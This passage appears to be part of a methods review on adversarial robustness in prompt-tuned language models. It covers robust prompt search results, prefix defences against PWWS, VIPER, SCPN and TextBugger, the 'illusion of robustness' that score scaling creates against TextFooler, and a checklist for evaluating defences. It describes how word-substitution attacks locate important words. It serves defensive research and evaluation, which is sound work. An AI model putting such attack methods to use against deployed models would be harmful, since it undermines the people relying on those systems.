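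With the robust objective, the search averaged 75.6% accuracy across 32 tasks, compared with 71.9% without it. Accuracy improved on 18 tasks, stayed the same on eight and fell on six. The weakest tasks, which a worst-case objective should help most, barely gained. Average accuracy on the eight tasks where the ordinary search scored below 50% rose from 34.0% to 34.4%, and the lowest score was 15% with both methods.

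The abstract reports a much larger gain under distribution shift for rewriting text in a formal style, from 61.3% to 85–90%, but the detailed results for that task show a rise from 63% to 68%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the average over 32 tasks is the safer figure. That average isn't evidence about adversarial text, because the test examples were not altered to fool the model.

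### A prompt that activates the same neurons

Ackermann and Ohmer suggest searching for a prompt that activates a task's skill neurons on both clean and adversarial data, then transferring it to other tasks of the same type. They haven't tested this.

One way to do it would be to tune the prompt on pairs of original and altered texts, with a penalty for any difference in the skill neurons' activations:

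L(x) + L(x′) + λ Σ (a(N, x) − a(N, x′))²,

where x′ is the altered text and the sum runs over the skill neurons N. The experiment should include a prompt tuned on the same pairs with λ = 0. Otherwise a gain could come simply from training on adversarial examples.

Yang and Liu's results give a reason to doubt this approach. Their correction worked better in the bottom layers than in the top ones, which they attribute to errors accumulating from layer to layer. Skill neurons are mostly in the upper layers, so if the damage starts lower down, forcing them to agree may not address its cause. A prompt that makes these neurons equally inactive on both texts would also satisfy the penalty without helping.

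### How a defence can look better than it is

A defence may work only against the attack used to train it. Yang and Liu added examples from the PWWS attack to SST-2, trained prefixes on the combined data, and measured accuracy after different numbers of passes through it.

| Passes with PWWS examples | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
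| 20 | 87.2 | 48.1 | 42.1 | 48.1 | 47.0 |
| 50 | 86.8 | 55.1 | 35.0 | 44.7 | 49.4 |
| 100 | 91.2 | 56.6 | 23.0 | 38.6 | 45.1 |

Increasing training from 20 to 100 passes improved accuracy under PWWS but lowered it by 19 points under VIPER and by nearly 10 under SCPN. Testing only PWWS would therefore give the false impression that longer training keeps improving robustness in general.

Making prompts more robust can also lower clean accuracy. After 20 passes with SCPN's paraphrases, accuracy under that attack rose from 31.6% to 54.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 72.3%.

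Adversarial examples made against the undefended model are a weak test of a new defence, because the defence may block them but leave the model vulnerable to others. When testing a test-time correction, researchers must let the attacker query the whole system, including the step that tunes the second prefix. Success on texts made against the original prefix shows only that the correction blocks those particular alterations.

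Even a fresh attack can fail without the model being any more robust. TextFooler chooses which words to replace by measuring how much deleting each one changes the model's confidence. For two classes, that confidence is 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is the difference between the two label scores. If deleting a word lowers z from 2 to 1.8, confidence falls from 88% to 86%, which indicates that the word matters. If the model multiplied all its scores by ten, z would fall from 20 to 18, and 32-bit arithmetic would round both confidences to exactly 1. TextFooler could then no longer use confidence to identify important words, even though the model's answers would be unchanged. Wang and Lin describe such effects as an "illusion of robustness".

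Their best defence divides the scores by about ten during training to correct overconfidence. With it, RoBERTa-base kept 48.9% accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler, and training took only 1.1 times as long as usual. But the model can offset the division by learning scores about ten times larger. If the division stops after training, the model becomes extremely confident, and the attack may fail because of rounding. The 48.9% is convincing only if the attack still fails after the attacker rescales the scores.

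A study that claims to make tuned prompts more robust should therefore include these checks:

- Run the attack again on the defended system, with the final prompt and any test-time correction in place.
- Rescale the model's scores before the attack, so that extreme confidence can't hide its weaknesses.
- Include attacks of a kind that played no part in training, and choose settings such as ε without using the final test data.
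- Report clean accuracy alongside adversarial accuracy, and compare both with chance level and the majority rate.
- Give the undefended prompt the same training time, and compare the defence with random noise of the same size.
- Test on AdvGLUE as well. Rescaling the scores changes no answers there, so a defence that only confuses the attacker's search won't raise its accuracy.
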